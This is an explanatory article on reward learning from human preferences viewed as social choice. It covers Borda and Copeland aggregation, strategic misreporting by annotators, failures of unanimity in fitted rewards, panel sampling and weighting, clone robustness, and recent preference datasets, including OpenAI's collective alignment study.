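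A Condorcet winner always has an above-average Borda score, so it never ranks last. It wins more than half the votes against every rival, which puts its Borda score above 0.5, and the average over all responses is exactly 0.5.

Supporters of A can also complain that B's lead comes entirely from response C, which nobody ranks first. If the developer had left C off the list, A would have won 60 to 40. Defenders of Borda can answer that the 40% gave useful information when they ranked the biting speech below a refusal. But a ranking can't show whether the 60% find B almost as good as A or much worse, so these comparisons can't settle the dispute.

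### Voting against B to help A

The 60% can get what they want by lying. If they choose C whenever they see B and C together, as though their ranking were A, C, B, then B's win probability against C falls from 100% to 40%. The Borda scores become 0.6 for A, 0.4 for B and 0.5 for C, so A comes first.

B falls below A if just over a third of A's supporters misreport. When a share x of the whole panel misreports, B's Borda score is (0.4 + 1 − x)/2, which drops below A's 0.6 once x passes 20%.

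If all of A's supporters claim to rank A, C, B, the other 40% can retaliate by claiming to rank C, B, A. Everyone then claims to prefer C to B, and the Borda scores are 0.6 for A, 0.2 for B and 0.7 for C, so the model learns to refuse. The minority prefers this to the biting speech, but everyone likes it less than the gentle speech that honest answers would have produced.

Siththaranjan and colleagues note that this weakness of Borda is well known in voting theory, and that RLHF inherits it. The result shows that annotators can have a reason to misreport, but not that they do. A contractor who judges unrelated pairs for an hourly wage has little to gain from misreporting and can't see how others vote. But stakeholders may care a great deal about what the model does, and members of an organised group could agree on their answers beforehand. A developer who moves from contractors to stakeholders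 should therefore worry more about misreporting.

Changing the voting rule would not remove the problem entirely. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem states that if voters may hold any ranking of three or more options, and each option can win, then every rule that always picks a single winner either gives one voter all the power or sometimes rewards misreporting. Restricting what people can report can avoid this. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) represents each annotator's view as a set of weights on features of a response, and takes the median weight for each feature. If an annotator's true weight is positive and the median is negative, the annotator cannot make the median positive by misreporting. Exaggerating the weight doesn't change the median, and reporting a negative weight can only lower it. Extending this protection to the trained policy also requires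 an assumption about which policies are possible.

### Taking a majority vote before fitting

Some developers ask several annotators about the same pair of responses and keep only the majority's choice, which changes the voting rule. Halpern and colleagues say that many prominent projects do this and treat the size of the split as noise.

The proof above still applies, but each win probability is now either 1 or 0. A response's average win probability becomes the share of its rivals that it beats by majority vote. Ranking responses by how many rivals they beat this way is the Copeland rule, as Xiao, Shi and colleagues show in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (2025). In the 60/40 example, A beats two rivals, B beats one and C beats none, so A comes first. A Condorcet winner beats every rival by majority vote, so it always gets the top score.

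The drawback is that the majority vote removes the 40% from the data. The reward model receives the same comparisons it would have received if everyone had ranked the responses A, B, C, so a 51% majority produces the same training data as a unanimous panel.

Small panels make this worse. If a developer asks five people drawn at random from the 60/40 population to compare A and B, there is a 32% chance that most of them choose B. The majority vote would then record B as the clear winner, even though most of the population prefers A, whereas keeping all five judgements would have shown a close split.

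The size of A's lead in reward also no longer reflects how many people preferred it. A now wins every comparison in the data, so its lead depends on the penalty the developer uses or on when training stops. This arbitrary number affects how often the trained policy writes A.

### When a reward model reverses a unanimous preference

With free scores, the fit at least scores X above Y whenever every annotator prefers X to Y. Any annotator who ranks Y above a third response also ranks X above it, so X does at least as well as Y against every other response. X also wins their direct comparison, so its Borda score is higher. Voting theorists call this requirement Pareto optimality, and every standard voting rule meets it.

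A real reward model turns a response into a list of numbers, called features, and its final layer typically scores the response with a weighted sum of them. The scores can't be set independently, because changing a weight to fit one comparison changes the scores of the other responses too. *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback* (Ge, Halpern and colleagues, 2024) studies the simplest case, in which the features are fixed and only the weights are fitted. It proves that the resulting reward can rank two responses in the opposite order to every annotator. The proof applies to the Bradley–Terry loss and a wide class of alternatives, and it holds even when the data cover all pairs equally.

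The construction uses six responses. In the version below, the features are bluntness and detail. One group, 60% of the people, likes bluntness and gives three times as much weight to detail as to bluntness. The other 40% dislike bluntness and don't care about detail. Each response has a near-copy, marked with a dash.

| Response | Bluntness | Detail | Utility to the 60% | Utility to the 40% | Fitted reward |
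|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| D | 2 | 1 | 5 | −2 | 0.53 |
| D′ | 1.9 | 1 | 4.9 | −1.9 | 0.51 |
| E | 1 | 1 | 4 | −1 | 0.31 |
| E′ | 0.9 | 1 | 3.9 | −0.9 | 0.29 |
| F | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| F′ | −0.1 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.1 | −0.02 |

Both groups prefer F′ to F, but the fitted reward puts F ahead.

D, E and F alone show why. The groups rank them in opposite orders, so every pair splits 60 to 40, and the best-fitting scores are evenly spaced, 0.27 apart. Their bluntness levels are also evenly spaced, at 2, 1 and 0, so a weight of 0.27 on bluntness and none on detail gives the best possible fit. This fit ignores a feature that most of the panel values highly. Adding the near-copies changes the weights only slightly, to about 0.22 for bluntness and 0.09 for detail. Compared with F, F′ loses 0.022 for being less blunt and gains about 0.005 for its extra detail.

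The fit could put F′ ahead by giving more weight to detail, but this would disturb the scores of D and E, which appear in far more comparisons. *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules* (Hollender and Kraiczy, 2026) compares this to spending a limited budget. When annotators disagree about a pair, a large score gap in either direction raises the loss, so disagreement limits how large the weights can grow. Comparisons that are common, or between responses with very different features, most influence how the fit distributes that limited weight. In the table, D and F are twenty times as far apart in features as F and F′.

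The reversal in this example is small. With a gap of 0.02 and β = 5, training raises F's odds against F′ by about 9%. The construction depends on near-copies, so the reward model misorders two responses that it scores almost equally. The theorem rules out any general guarantee of unanimity, but it gives no estimate of how often reversals happen in practice or how large they are.

Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail when the reward is more flexible, whether it is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a neural network with one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two and suitable limits on its weights. This can happen with only three annotators and two features. Hollender and Kraiczy conjecture that the same is true of transformers, the kind of network that language models use.

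The proofs use more responses as the reward becomes more flexible. For polynomials of degree d, the construction needs d(d + 1) + 2 responses to one prompt, or 112 at degree 10, in carefully chosen positions. Developers who compare two to nine responses per prompt have far fewer than 112. But a reward model has to score hundreds of thousands of responses to different prompts with one set of parameters, and the constructions don't show how freely it can still score any one pair.

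Hollender and Kraiczy also consider the case where a developer treats written principles, such as helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, as the voters. Complete agreement on a pair of responses is rare with many annotators but common with only three principles. A failure of unanimity then means that a response can be more helpful, more honest and more harmless than another and still get a lower reward.

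Hollender and Kraiczy find a partial remedy in the data. If the differences between compared responses point in every direction equally often and all have the same length, a linear reward respects unanimity as long as at least two voters have different views. A developer can equalise the lengths by rescaling, but covering all directions may mean reweighting comparisons or collecting new ones. Even then, the reward may not agree with majorities, and Hollender and Kraiczy doubt that it should. If two camps hold opposite views, a rule that always follows the majority switches completely from one camp's weights to the other's as support passes 50%, even though a compromise might be better.

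Ge and colleagues prove that any rule that produces a linear reward from majority choices alone must also sometimes reverse a unanimous preference. Such a rule can't distinguish a unanimous choice from a 51 to 49 split. They design another rule that respects both majorities and unanimity, but it doesn't minimise a loss in the usual way.

Richer features expose more of the panel's disagreements. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (Dong, Yu and Poupart, 2026) splits a reward model's avoidable loss into two parts. One part comes from features too coarse to tell different responses apart, and the other from preferences that no single score could match, such as a cycle in which each of three responses beats the next with two-thirds of the vote. When the features can't distinguish two of the three responses, the model has to score those two equally, which hides the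 cycle. Features that distinguish all three reveal the cycle, but the model still can't fit it.

In experiments on ratings of jokes, rankings of sushi and comparisons of chatbot answers, Dong and colleagues often found the lowest total loss at an intermediate number of features. With unlimited data and the best possible fit, extra features couldn't raise the loss, because a model need not use them. So the theory doesn't support deliberately using coarse features, but it does suggest that as reward models improve, more of their remaining error will come from real disagreement among annotators.

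### When reward learning does respect majorities

Xiao and colleagues argue that RLHF works as well as it does, despite breaking many of the standard requirements for a voting rule, because developers usually collect only one judgement of each pair. Suppose exactly one annotator judges each pair of responses to a prompt, possibly a different annotator for each pair. Every win probability in the data is then 1 or 0, as it is after a majority vote, and ordinary fitting follows the Copeland rule. A response that wins all its recorded comparisons gets the highest score, and if the recorded comparisons form a consistent ranking, the fit reproduces it.

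The theorem is correct, but each of its majorities consists of one person. The 60/40 example shows how much this matters. Suppose a developer draws a separate annotator at random for each of the three pairs. Everyone prefers B to C, so the result depends on A's two comparisons:

| Recorded result | Chance | Top score |
|---|---|---|
| A beats both B and C | 36% | A |
| A beats B but loses to C | 24% | Three-way tie |
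| A loses to B | 40% | B |

The population's Condorcet winner comes first only 36% of the time. If one annotator judges all three pairs, which is closer to how OpenAI collected the InstructGPT rankings, the fit reproduces that annotator's ranking, so A comes first 60% of the time and B 40%. In the many datasets that have only two responses per prompt, the theorem guarantees only that the response an annotator chose will score higher than the one they rejected.

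A larger problem is that the theorem again assumes free scores. A dataset might contain a thousand prompts asking for satirical speeches about different politicians, each with a biting response, a gentle one and a refusal, and with one annotator comparing each pair. The theorem's condition holds on every prompt. But across the prompts, biting speeches beat gentle ones about 60% of the time and refusals about 60% of the time, while gentle speeches always beat refusals. If a reward model has learned to recognise the three kinds of response and gives each kind a single score, the best scores are close to 1.24 for biting speeches, 1.55 for gentle ones and 0 for refusals, so the gentle speech comes first again. The reward model would have to memorise each prompt's labels separately to get the theorem's result, but developers train reward models to generalise.

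Xiao and colleagues also acknowledge that, with one annotator per pair, the fit can still violate unanimity. If an annotator chooses X over Y, Y over Z and Z over X, all three get equal scores, even though every recorded comparison of X and Y favours X. They call the agreement with majorities "largely incidental", a by-product of saving money, and recommend taking a majority vote when several annotators judge each pair. With free scores, that procedure respects unanimity too, but Ge and colleagues' theorem shows that linear rewards lose this guarantee.

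RLHF may do well despite these results for a simpler reason. If a Bradley–Terry model describes the win probabilities, the response with the highest score beats every rival by a majority and also has the highest Borda score, so Borda and Copeland pick the same winner. The model will often be roughly right when annotators share a standard and differ mainly through error, as they might on factual questions or clear instructions. If most prompts are like that, a reward model can perform well on average whichever rule it follows. Its average performance would then reveal little about how it handles prompts like the request for a satirical speech, where the two rules choose different responses.

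## How the choice of people, prompts and pairs changes the reward

The results about the Borda rule assume that a developer knows the whole population's win probabilities and compares every pair of responses equally often. Real data cover only some people, some prompts and some pairs of responses. Halpern and colleagues note that a reward model therefore has to generalise to people the developer didn't ask, to new prompts, and to responses nobody judged. The choice of people, prompts or responses can change which response gets the highest reward, even if every annotator answers honestly and carefully.

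In the satirical speech example, 60% of the population ranked the biting speech (A) first, the gentle one (B) second and the refusal (C) third, while the other 40% ranked them B, C, A. B came first with a score of 0.7, ahead of A with 0.6.

### When the panel differs from the population

Let p be the share of the panel that ranks A first. A wins a share p of its comparisons with each rival, so its Borda score is p. B wins 1 − p of its comparisons with A and all of its comparisons with C, so its score is 1 − p/2. A therefore comes first when p exceeds two-thirds. If 70% of the panel ranks A first, A scores 0.70 and B scores 0.65, the reverse of the population's result.

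Bad luck alone can cause this. If a developer draws 40 people at random, about as many as OpenAI hired for InstructGPT, there is a 21% chance that more than two-thirds of them support A. With 400 people, the chance is well under 1%. But a bigger panel doesn't help if the recruitment method favours one side.

A developer who knows the true shares can correct the panel with weights. Each group's weight is its share of the population divided by its share of the panel. A's supporters get a weight of 0.6/0.7 = 6/7, and the others get 0.4/0.3 = 4/3. The weighted panel is 60/40 again, and B returns to first place.

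This correction reduces precision only a little when the panel's makeup differs slightly from the population's. If the 40% group made up only 5% of the panel, each of its members would need a weight of 8, and the result would depend heavily on a few people. By the usual approximation, 100 annotators on such a panel would give the developer about as much information as 28 drawn at random.

### What weights cannot repair

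A developer can't give more weight to a group's judgements if it asked nobody from that group. People within a group can also differ in ways that affected who joined the panel. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) describes Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by annotators in five countries. The instructions were in English, so every annotator needed some English. Giving more weight to the Hindi speakers on that panel wouldn't add the views of Hindi speakers who know no English.

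Developers also rarely know the trait that matters. They can record age and gender, but probably not whether someone prefers a refusal to a biting speech. Suppose a panel matches the population exactly on age, but 70% of the annotators in every age group support A. Every age weight is then 1, so A still comes first. Weighting by age works only if, within each age group, the people who joined hold the same mix of views as the people who didn't.

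Weighting by group also leaves prolific annotators with extra influence. Even on a panel with exactly the right 60/40 split, A comes first if each of A's supporters completes over a third more comparisons than each of the others. Real workloads vary far more. In Community Alignment, the median annotator completed 26 conversations and the busiest completed 249. Zhang and colleagues note that 28 of the 115 annotators behind Anthropic's early public dataset supplied most of its comparisons. That dataset doesn't identify who made each comparison, so its users can't correct the imbalance.

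If the data shows which annotator made each comparison, a developer can divide each comparison's weight by the number of comparisons that annotator completed. Everyone then counts equally, but the fit becomes noisier, since one hurried judgement from one person has as much influence as another person's 200. PRISM mostly avoided unequal contributions by asking each participant for six conversations, and it provides a balanced subset to deal with the people who did more or fewer.

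Even when the mix of people and the mix of pairs are each right, the reward also depends on which people judge which pairs. Suppose A's supporters make 60% of all comparisons, and annotators judge each of the three pairs equally often, but A's supporters make 90% of the A–B comparisons and only 30% of the A–C comparisons. A's average is still 0.6, while B's falls to 0.55, so A comes first. This could happen whenever annotators choose what to work on or write their own prompts. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) therefore describes training data by a joint distribution over annotators and questions. *Representative Social Choice* (2024), from CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley, similarly models a population as a finite sample of person–issue pairs.

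### How often annotators see each pair

The Bradley–Terry loss gives more weight to pairs that annotators compare more often. Comparing some pairs more often than others can therefore change how the reward ranks responses when people disagree in ways the model can't fit.

Suppose the panel is exactly 60/40, but annotators compare A with B more often than they compare either with C. If A and B had equal scores, the best fit would predict that A beats B 50% of the time and that each beats C 80% of the time. In the data, A beats B 60% of the time, 10 points more than predicted, and beats C 60% of the time, 20 points less than predicted. These errors cancel when annotators make exactly two A–B comparisons for every A–C comparison. With more A–B comparisons than that, the fit scores A above B, although nobody's opinion has changed.

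| A–B comparisons for each comparison of another pair | A's reward minus B's |
|---|---|
| 1 | −0.31 |
| 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.19 |
| 10 | 0.31 |

Developers seldom set these frequencies deliberately. They usually sample responses from a model and pair them up, so the frequencies depend on what the model tends to write. Halpern and colleagues define a response's Borda score as the chance that it beats a candidate drawn at random from this source. In the example, A comes first whenever fewer than one candidate in five is a refusal. The same people's views would therefore produce a different reward if the developer sampled from a model that refuses less.

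Asking annotators to pick a favourite has a similar effect. The usual way to turn a favourite into training data is to record it as beating each of the other responses. If the panel sees all three speeches at once, 60% choose A, which counts as a win over B and a win over C. The other 40% choose B, which counts as a win over A and a win over C. The data then contain no win for C over A, although 40% of the panel prefer C to A. A gets the highest reward, about 0.41 above B's.

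Annotators' time is expensive, which is a good reason not to pair responses at random. Chouliaras and Chatzopoulos (2025), in *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment*, simulated comparisons among 100 items to test several ways of choosing pairs. Their best method borrows from Swiss chess tournaments, where players meet opponents with similar scores. After each round, it pairs the items whose next result is hardest to predict, measured by P(A over B) × P(B over A), which is highest when both items are equally likely to win. Random pairing needed more than 17,500 comparisons to estimate the items' values better than this method did with fewer than 2,500 on average.

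The simulation gave every item one true value, so it couldn't show what happens when people disagree. In the speech example, A and B are the two leading responses, and a method that selects close contests would often pair them. That might save money, but it could move A into first place. A developer can undo the effect by dividing each comparison's weight by how often its pair appears, as long as every pair appears sometimes.

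### What a finite sample can recover

So far we have assumed that the developer has unlimited judgements of each pair. Pukdee and colleagues show that when judgements are limited, how well the fit recovers the target scores depends on two quantities.

The first is the margin, the true gap between two responses' scores. The fit orders a pair correctly whenever its error in estimating the gap is smaller than the gap, so well-separated responses are easier to rank. Smaller margins take many more judgements to detect. For an 80% chance of detecting a split at the 5% significance level, a developer needs nearly 200 independent judgements if the split is 60/40 and nearly 20,000 if it is 51/49.

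The second is connectivity, or how well the compared pairs determine the relative scores of the responses that matter. Suppose annotators compare A with B, and C with D, but never compare across the two pairs. Adding 10 to the scores of both C and D leaves every prediction about the data unchanged, so the data can't determine whether A is better than C, and connectivity is zero. One comparison between A and C would make it positive but low, because that judgement would be the only evidence of how the scores in one pair relate to those in the other.

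Pukdee and colleagues extend this idea to reward models that share parameters across responses. Take any two reward functions, f and g, that the model could represent, and compute

(average squared difference between f's and g's score gaps on the compared pairs) ÷ (variance of f − g over the responses of interest).

Connectivity is the smallest value this ratio can take. It is low if two rewards can nearly agree about everything in the data and still disagree about the responses the developer cares about. When a Bradley–Terry model is right and the reward model can express it, then with high probability, for any gap k,

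share of pairs ordered correctly ≥ share of pairs with a true gap of at least k − D × complexity / (k² × connectivity).

Here D is a constant. The complexity term is larger for more flexible reward models and shrinks with more data. Halving the connectivity doubles the penalty, as does doubling the complexity term.

Pukdee and colleagues checked whether this matters in practice by training simple reward models on 10,000 pairs from each of four datasets. They tested all four on general instructions from one of those datasets, UltraFeedback, using another reward model's judgements as the correct answers.

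| Training data | Average margin | Connectivity (× 10⁻⁴) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data | 10.8 | 3.3 | 74.0% |
| PKU-SafeRLHF, mostly about safety | 10.5 | 0.9 | 74.8% |
| SHP, from Reddit | 8.8 | 15.1 | 78.4% |
| UltraFeedback | 11.3 | 9.0 | 82.2% |

SHP did better than the two safety-related datasets despite its smaller margins, which fits the theory. But PKU-SafeRLHF slightly beat Anthropic's data with about a quarter of the connectivity, and UltraFeedback had the advantage of being tested on prompts like its own. Four datasets are too few to separate these explanations. In simulations, choosing pairs to raise connectivity improved accuracy only when the margins were large enough.

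Neither quantity measures whether the target is fair. A well-connected dataset from a 70% panel would accurately recover that panel's ranking, with A first.

### Near-duplicate responses

Language models often write the same answer several times in slightly different words. Developers can merge exact copies, but paraphrases are harder to find and can change the reward.

In the panel with 70% support for A, A's average win rate is 0.70 and B's is 0.65. If the developer adds a second refusal that says the same thing as C in different words, A still beats every rival 70% of the time. But B wins all its comparisons with the new refusal, so B's average rises to (0.3 + 1 + 1)/3, or 0.77. B now ranks first, even though the developer has learned nothing new about the annotators.

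Adding near-copies of a response can even lower its score. In the original 60/40 population, three near-copies of the gentle speech reduce B's score from 0.7 to 0.58, below A's 0.6. B does best in its comparisons with the refusal, and these now make up a smaller part of its average.

Voting theorists call a rule independent of clones if adding a duplicate candidate can't change the result, a condition that Nicolaus Tideman introduced in 1987. Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang (2025), in *Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, adapt it to rewards. Their definition uses a measure of distance between responses and assumes that the data contain the true win probabilities. A method is robust to approximate clones if, for any list of responses and any tolerance δ, there is a distance ε such that adding a response within ε of an existing one has two effects:

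- The original and its near-copy get rewards within δ of each other.
- The reward of every response already on the list changes by at most δ.

Standard fitting passes the first test and fails the second. In the example with two refusals, B's Borda score jumps from 0.65 to 0.77 however closely the copy's wording matches the original's, so no ε works for a small δ.

Procaccia and colleagues fix this by giving each response a weight. They represent responses as points in a space of possible responses, and a response's weight is the share of that space that lies closer to it than to any other response on the list. They then multiply the loss for each comparison by the weights of both responses.

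In their worked example, the space is a unit square with responses at three of its corners, (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1), which have weights of 0.375, 0.25 and 0.375. Adding a near-copy of the third response at (0.9, 1) changes the first two weights only slightly, to 0.34 and 0.24. The third response's weight falls to 0.025 and its near-copy gets 0.395, so together they have about as much weight as the original had alone. In the speech example, if two refusals shared the weight of one, A would stay in first place on the 70% panel.

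Procaccia and colleagues prove that the weighted loss meets their definition if annotators value similar responses similarly. They also tested it on the prompt "Describe Paris". GPT-4o-mini wrote the descriptions and played three types of annotator, who cared to different degrees about food, art and romance. With standard fitting, romance had the highest average reward until the researchers added near-copies, and then art did. With the weighted loss, the averages barely changed. They present this as an example of the problem, not as evidence of how common it is. Their theory assumes many judgements of every pair, whereas in ordinary data most responses appear only once. They suggest grouping similar responses first and treating each group as one response.

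The weights depend on how the distance between responses is measured. Halpern and colleagues observe that the method replaces finding duplicates with deciding when two responses count as close. If the measure mostly reflects subject matter, a kind refusal and a sneering one will count as copies, although annotators may care a great deal about the difference. The weights also don't reflect how many people want a response or how often a model would write it. An odd response with no close neighbours can get a large weight, and the scores of all other responses then depend heavily on how they fare against it.

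### Which prompts annotators judge

The mix of prompts matters because a reward model uses the same parameters for all of them. Suppose 40% of people prefer a gentle response to a biting one when the user wants satire, and 90% do when the user has lost a relative. If the reward model could learn only one weight for gentleness, it would favour whichever style won more comparisons overall. Once requests for satire made up more than 80% of the training prompts, it would favour biting responses even when the user had lost a relative.

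Real reward models can easily distinguish these two prompts. The danger is greater with an unfamiliar prompt, where the model has to rely on patterns from prompts that only partly resemble it. Wojtowicz and colleagues use one distribution for the questions annotators judged and another for the questions the model will receive in use. They use the second to measure how well a person fares.

One way to narrow the gap is to let annotators write the prompts. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, asked participants for two conversations about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial. They then sorted the opening prompts into 22 topics. The type of conversation significantly affected which topics people raised. Some demographic traits did too, though every topic included prompts from a wide mix of people. So changing the panel or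 a single line of the instructions may also change the prompts.

When annotators write their own prompts, usually only one person judges each prompt. Community Alignment therefore also includes prompts that the researchers prepared, and at least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, which shows how opinion splits on a given question. But the researchers generated the prepared prompts with a language model, which they told to avoid politics, physical and mental health, human rights and several other sensitive subjects. Annotators could raise those subjects in their own prompts, but a second person seldom judged those prompts.

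### Responses that annotators never see

People can choose only from the responses they are shown. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a user who writes "I'm struggling with a loss". Some people would want a reply that draws on their faith, but the model generating the candidates may write only secular ones.

To find out how common this is, they used the polling company YouGov to survey nationally representative samples of 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as a request for a wedding toast or for help talking to one's mother, with four responses to each. Researchers had picked two responses to express opposite values and one to strike a balance. The fourth was the default answer of the language model Llama 3.3.

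The analysis used two scales from the World Values Survey, a long-running international study. One runs from traditional values, such as religion and deference to authority, to secular-rational values. The other runs from survival values, which stress economic and physical security, to self-expression values. Within every country, people's choices varied widely on both scales, with the largest number near the middle.

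Zhang and colleagues then gave the same prompts to 21 language models and had GPT-4o place the answers on the same scales. Its placements matched the researchers' own labels 80–91% of the time. In English, nearly all the models' average scores fell in the corner that combines secular-rational and self-expression values. 59% of people leaned further towards traditional or survival values than any of the models did.

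The 41% figure leaves out every choice of the default Llama answer, which people in the United States chose 61% of the time and people in India 35%. Zhang and colleagues excluded it because it usually leaned towards self-expression or secular-rational values, so including it would have given one side two of the four options. When they put it back, the results shifted towards self-expression, but many people in every country still leaned towards survival values, and opinion stayed balanced between traditional and secular-rational values. The 41% shouldn't be read as the share of people who are content with what models write, because people may like the default answer for its clarity, whatever its values. The models were also of the generation of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so newer ones may have a different range.

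The finding about candidate sets is more relevant to rewards. Averaged across models, only 15% of sets of four independent responses to a prompt included one that expressed traditional values, and 30% included one that expressed survival values. Raising the temperature, which makes a model's choice of words more random, did not reliably make the values more varied. They mostly stayed the same even though the wording varied.

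As a remedy, Zhang and colleagues have one model write all four responses together, with the instruction to "generate four responses that represent diverse values". They call this negatively correlated sampling, because including one kind of response makes another of the same kind less likely. The instruction names no particular values, yet the share of sets with a traditional response rose from 15% to 60%, and the share with a survival response from 30% to 53%.

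They also tested whether better candidates lead to better learning. They took the prompts from PRISM and prepared three sets of candidates: independent responses from one model, PRISM's original responses from 21 models, and varied responses from one model. GPT-4o then acted as an annotator with a fixed preference, for instance always choosing the most traditional response. The researchers trained models on its choices, and GPT-4o judged how often the trained model's answers fitted the preference better than the untrained model's. A score of 50% means that training had no effect. These are the results for a small Llama model trained with direct preference optimisation:

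| Preference to learn | One model, independent | 21 models, independent | One model, varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secular-rational | 53% | 53% | 70% |
| Traditional | 49% | 56% | 81% |
| Self-expression | 68% | 63% | 96% |
| Survival | 51% | 62% | 81% |

Varied candidates from one model beat independent candidates from 21 models, even for the values that models already tend to express. Most of the other training methods showed the same pattern. The clearest exception was the simplest method, which only puts ten examples of preferred responses in the prompt. Under this method, the small model failed to learn survival values from any of the three sets, and did slightly worse with varied candidates than with PRISM's originals.

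Because GPT-4o both chose the responses and judged the results, the experiment shows that a consistent preference is hard to learn from uniform candidates. It doesn't show how well varied sampling works with human annotators, whose preferences are less consistent. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that they tested only these two scales, so varied sampling may help less with other kinds of disagreement.

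Varied sampling also affects which response comes first. Suppose a model asked for satirical speeches refuses one time in ten. With independent sampling, refusals are too rare among the candidates to affect the order much, and A comes first. If the developer asks for varied responses and a third of them are refusals, B comes first. The second set gives a much better measurement of how many people prefer a refusal to a biting speech, but it also gives that preference more influence on the reward. A developer can keep the better measurement and set the influence separately by collecting judgements on varied candidates, then reweighting the comparisons to a stated mix of responses. Someone still has to choose the mix, and in this example that choice determines whether A or B comes first.

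## Who has been asked, and how their answers differed

The early preference datasets came from small groups of hired annotators, such as OpenAI's roughly 40 contractors. The 115 annotators behind Anthropic's 2022 dataset made 169,352 comparisons, all in English and with one annotator per prompt. Because that dataset doesn't identify its annotators, researchers can't use it to tell whether different kinds of people preferred different responses. Researchers have since asked thousands more people and recorded who gave each answer.

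### Experts and public panels

Some questions call for annotators who know the subject. Lamparth and colleagues (2025), in *Moving Beyond Medical Exam Questions*, had mental-health clinicians write and annotate 203 questions about everyday practice, each with five possible answers. Where several answers were defensible, the researchers kept the spread of the clinicians' preferences instead of naming one correct answer. These preferences can show where clinicians disagree, but not what patients would want, because no patients were asked.

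PRISM recruited a varied group of 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to language models and judge the responses. Only 473 of them, in the United States and the United Kingdom, form samples balanced on age, gender and ethnicity. Participants wrote their own prompts, so two groups may favour different responses because they asked about different things, not because they have different preferences.

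For Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues hired 3,603 annotators through a data-labelling platform, at $28 to $90 an hour. Two-thirds of the comparisons are in languages other than English, and annotators explained 44% of their choices in writing. A subset of 2,215 annotators is balanced on age, gender and ethnicity, but they are all people who do labelling work, and the researchers avoid calling the subset representative. They use that word only for their YouGov survey, which also matched each country's population on education and region.

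| Panel | People | Countries | People judging each prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 1,500 | 75 | 1 |
| Community Alignment | 3,603 | 5 | At least 10 on 2,582 prompts |
| YouGov survey | 15,000 | 5 | About 1,000 per country |

The last column matters most for studying disagreement. With a thousand people per country, the survey can estimate a country's split on a prompt to within about three percentage points. Ten annotators can show that a split exists, but not how large it is. The trade-off is that the survey covers only 60 prompts.

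People can also vote on principles. For *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), researchers from Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project invited about 1,000 Americans to vote on statements about how an AI model should behave, and to add their own. They then trained a model on the principles that won support. These votes don't depend on which responses a model wrote. But they also don't show whether two people who both vote for neutrality would agree on which of two answers about immigration is neutral.

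### OpenAI's study of its own rules

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes the company's attempt to check its written rules against the views of a panel. OpenAI recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries and showed them prompts for which the ideal response might be a matter of opinion. For each prompt, they ranked four responses, explained their ranking, rated criteria for a good answer, and wrote their own. Each person assessed between 5 and 20 prompts, with a median time of about 22 minutes per prompt.

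Participants could write their explanations in their own language but had to be able to read English. Three-quarters lived in the United States, Mexico, South Africa or the Netherlands, and only 38 people lived in India. We can therefore learn little from the results about most of the 19 countries individually.

The participants never read the Model Spec, OpenAI's document on how its models should behave. To compare their views with the document, researchers gave it to GPT-5 Thinking and had the model rank the same responses according to it. On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high on honesty, expressing uncertainty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

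The 80% figure measures agreement with one model's reading of the document. OpenAI acknowledges that a sentence such as "The model should generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum" could support many rankings. The ranker had also learned from data about human preferences, so it may have agreed with people partly for reasons unrelated to the document.

The figure also depends on how different the four responses were. One prompt asked whether people should stop eating beef. Response A listed considerations on several sides, B stressed personal freedom, C defended beef as part of many cultures, and D said people should definitely stop. Of the 14 people who ranked them, 12 put D last or tied for last. Any ranker that marks down one-sided lectures would agree with most people about D, however it decided the closer choice between A and B. The figure would probably have been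 lower if the four responses had differed less.

Participants disagreed about which questions were matters of opinion. In 47% of 18,384 assessments, they said the right answer depended on a person's values or culture, and in 29% they said there was a single correct answer. In the rest, they were unsure or thought it depended on something else. In 41% of assessments, participants said they were not at all likely to ask a chatbot anything similar. So the hard cases OpenAI chose for the study may be quite unlike the ones its users raise.

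### From rankings to changes in the rules

OpenAI tried two ways of turning disagreements into proposals. In one, a reasoning model looked for patterns in the disagreements, drafted changes to the document, and kept those that made the ranker agree more with the participants. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model then checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that participants would want the model to pick up on indirect signs of suicidal intent, a preference the automated method missed. But a researcher can't read every response if the panel grows much larger.

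Some proposals clarified wording where the document already intended what participants wanted, while others would have changed a principle. OpenAI adopted some, deferred others, and decided against the rest, either on principle or because they weren't feasible. It says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules that are higher in its hierarchy of instructions, which has the company's own rules at the top.

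OpenAI's reasons for caution concern the subjects where the panel's judgements differed most from the document. Permissive rules about political content might allow mass manipulation, which a person judging one political answer has no reason to consider. Participants also judged erotica without having to weigh children's safety or emotional reliance on the model. These are fair objections to deriving a rule directly from the rankings. But acting on them meant that the company's staff made the final decision on exactly the questions where the public disagreed with them, and nobody asked the participants whether the final wording reflected what they meant. Whether such an exercise makes the rules more legitimate is a separate question, and OpenAI doubts that a heavily automated process would.

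### Personal and world rankings

Each participant ranked the four responses twice, first by personal preference and then by what would be best for the world. On the beef prompt, 6 of the 14 people gave a different ranking the second time.

| | A better | B better | Tied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal ranking | 7 | 6 | 1 |
| World ranking | 8 | 3 | 3 |

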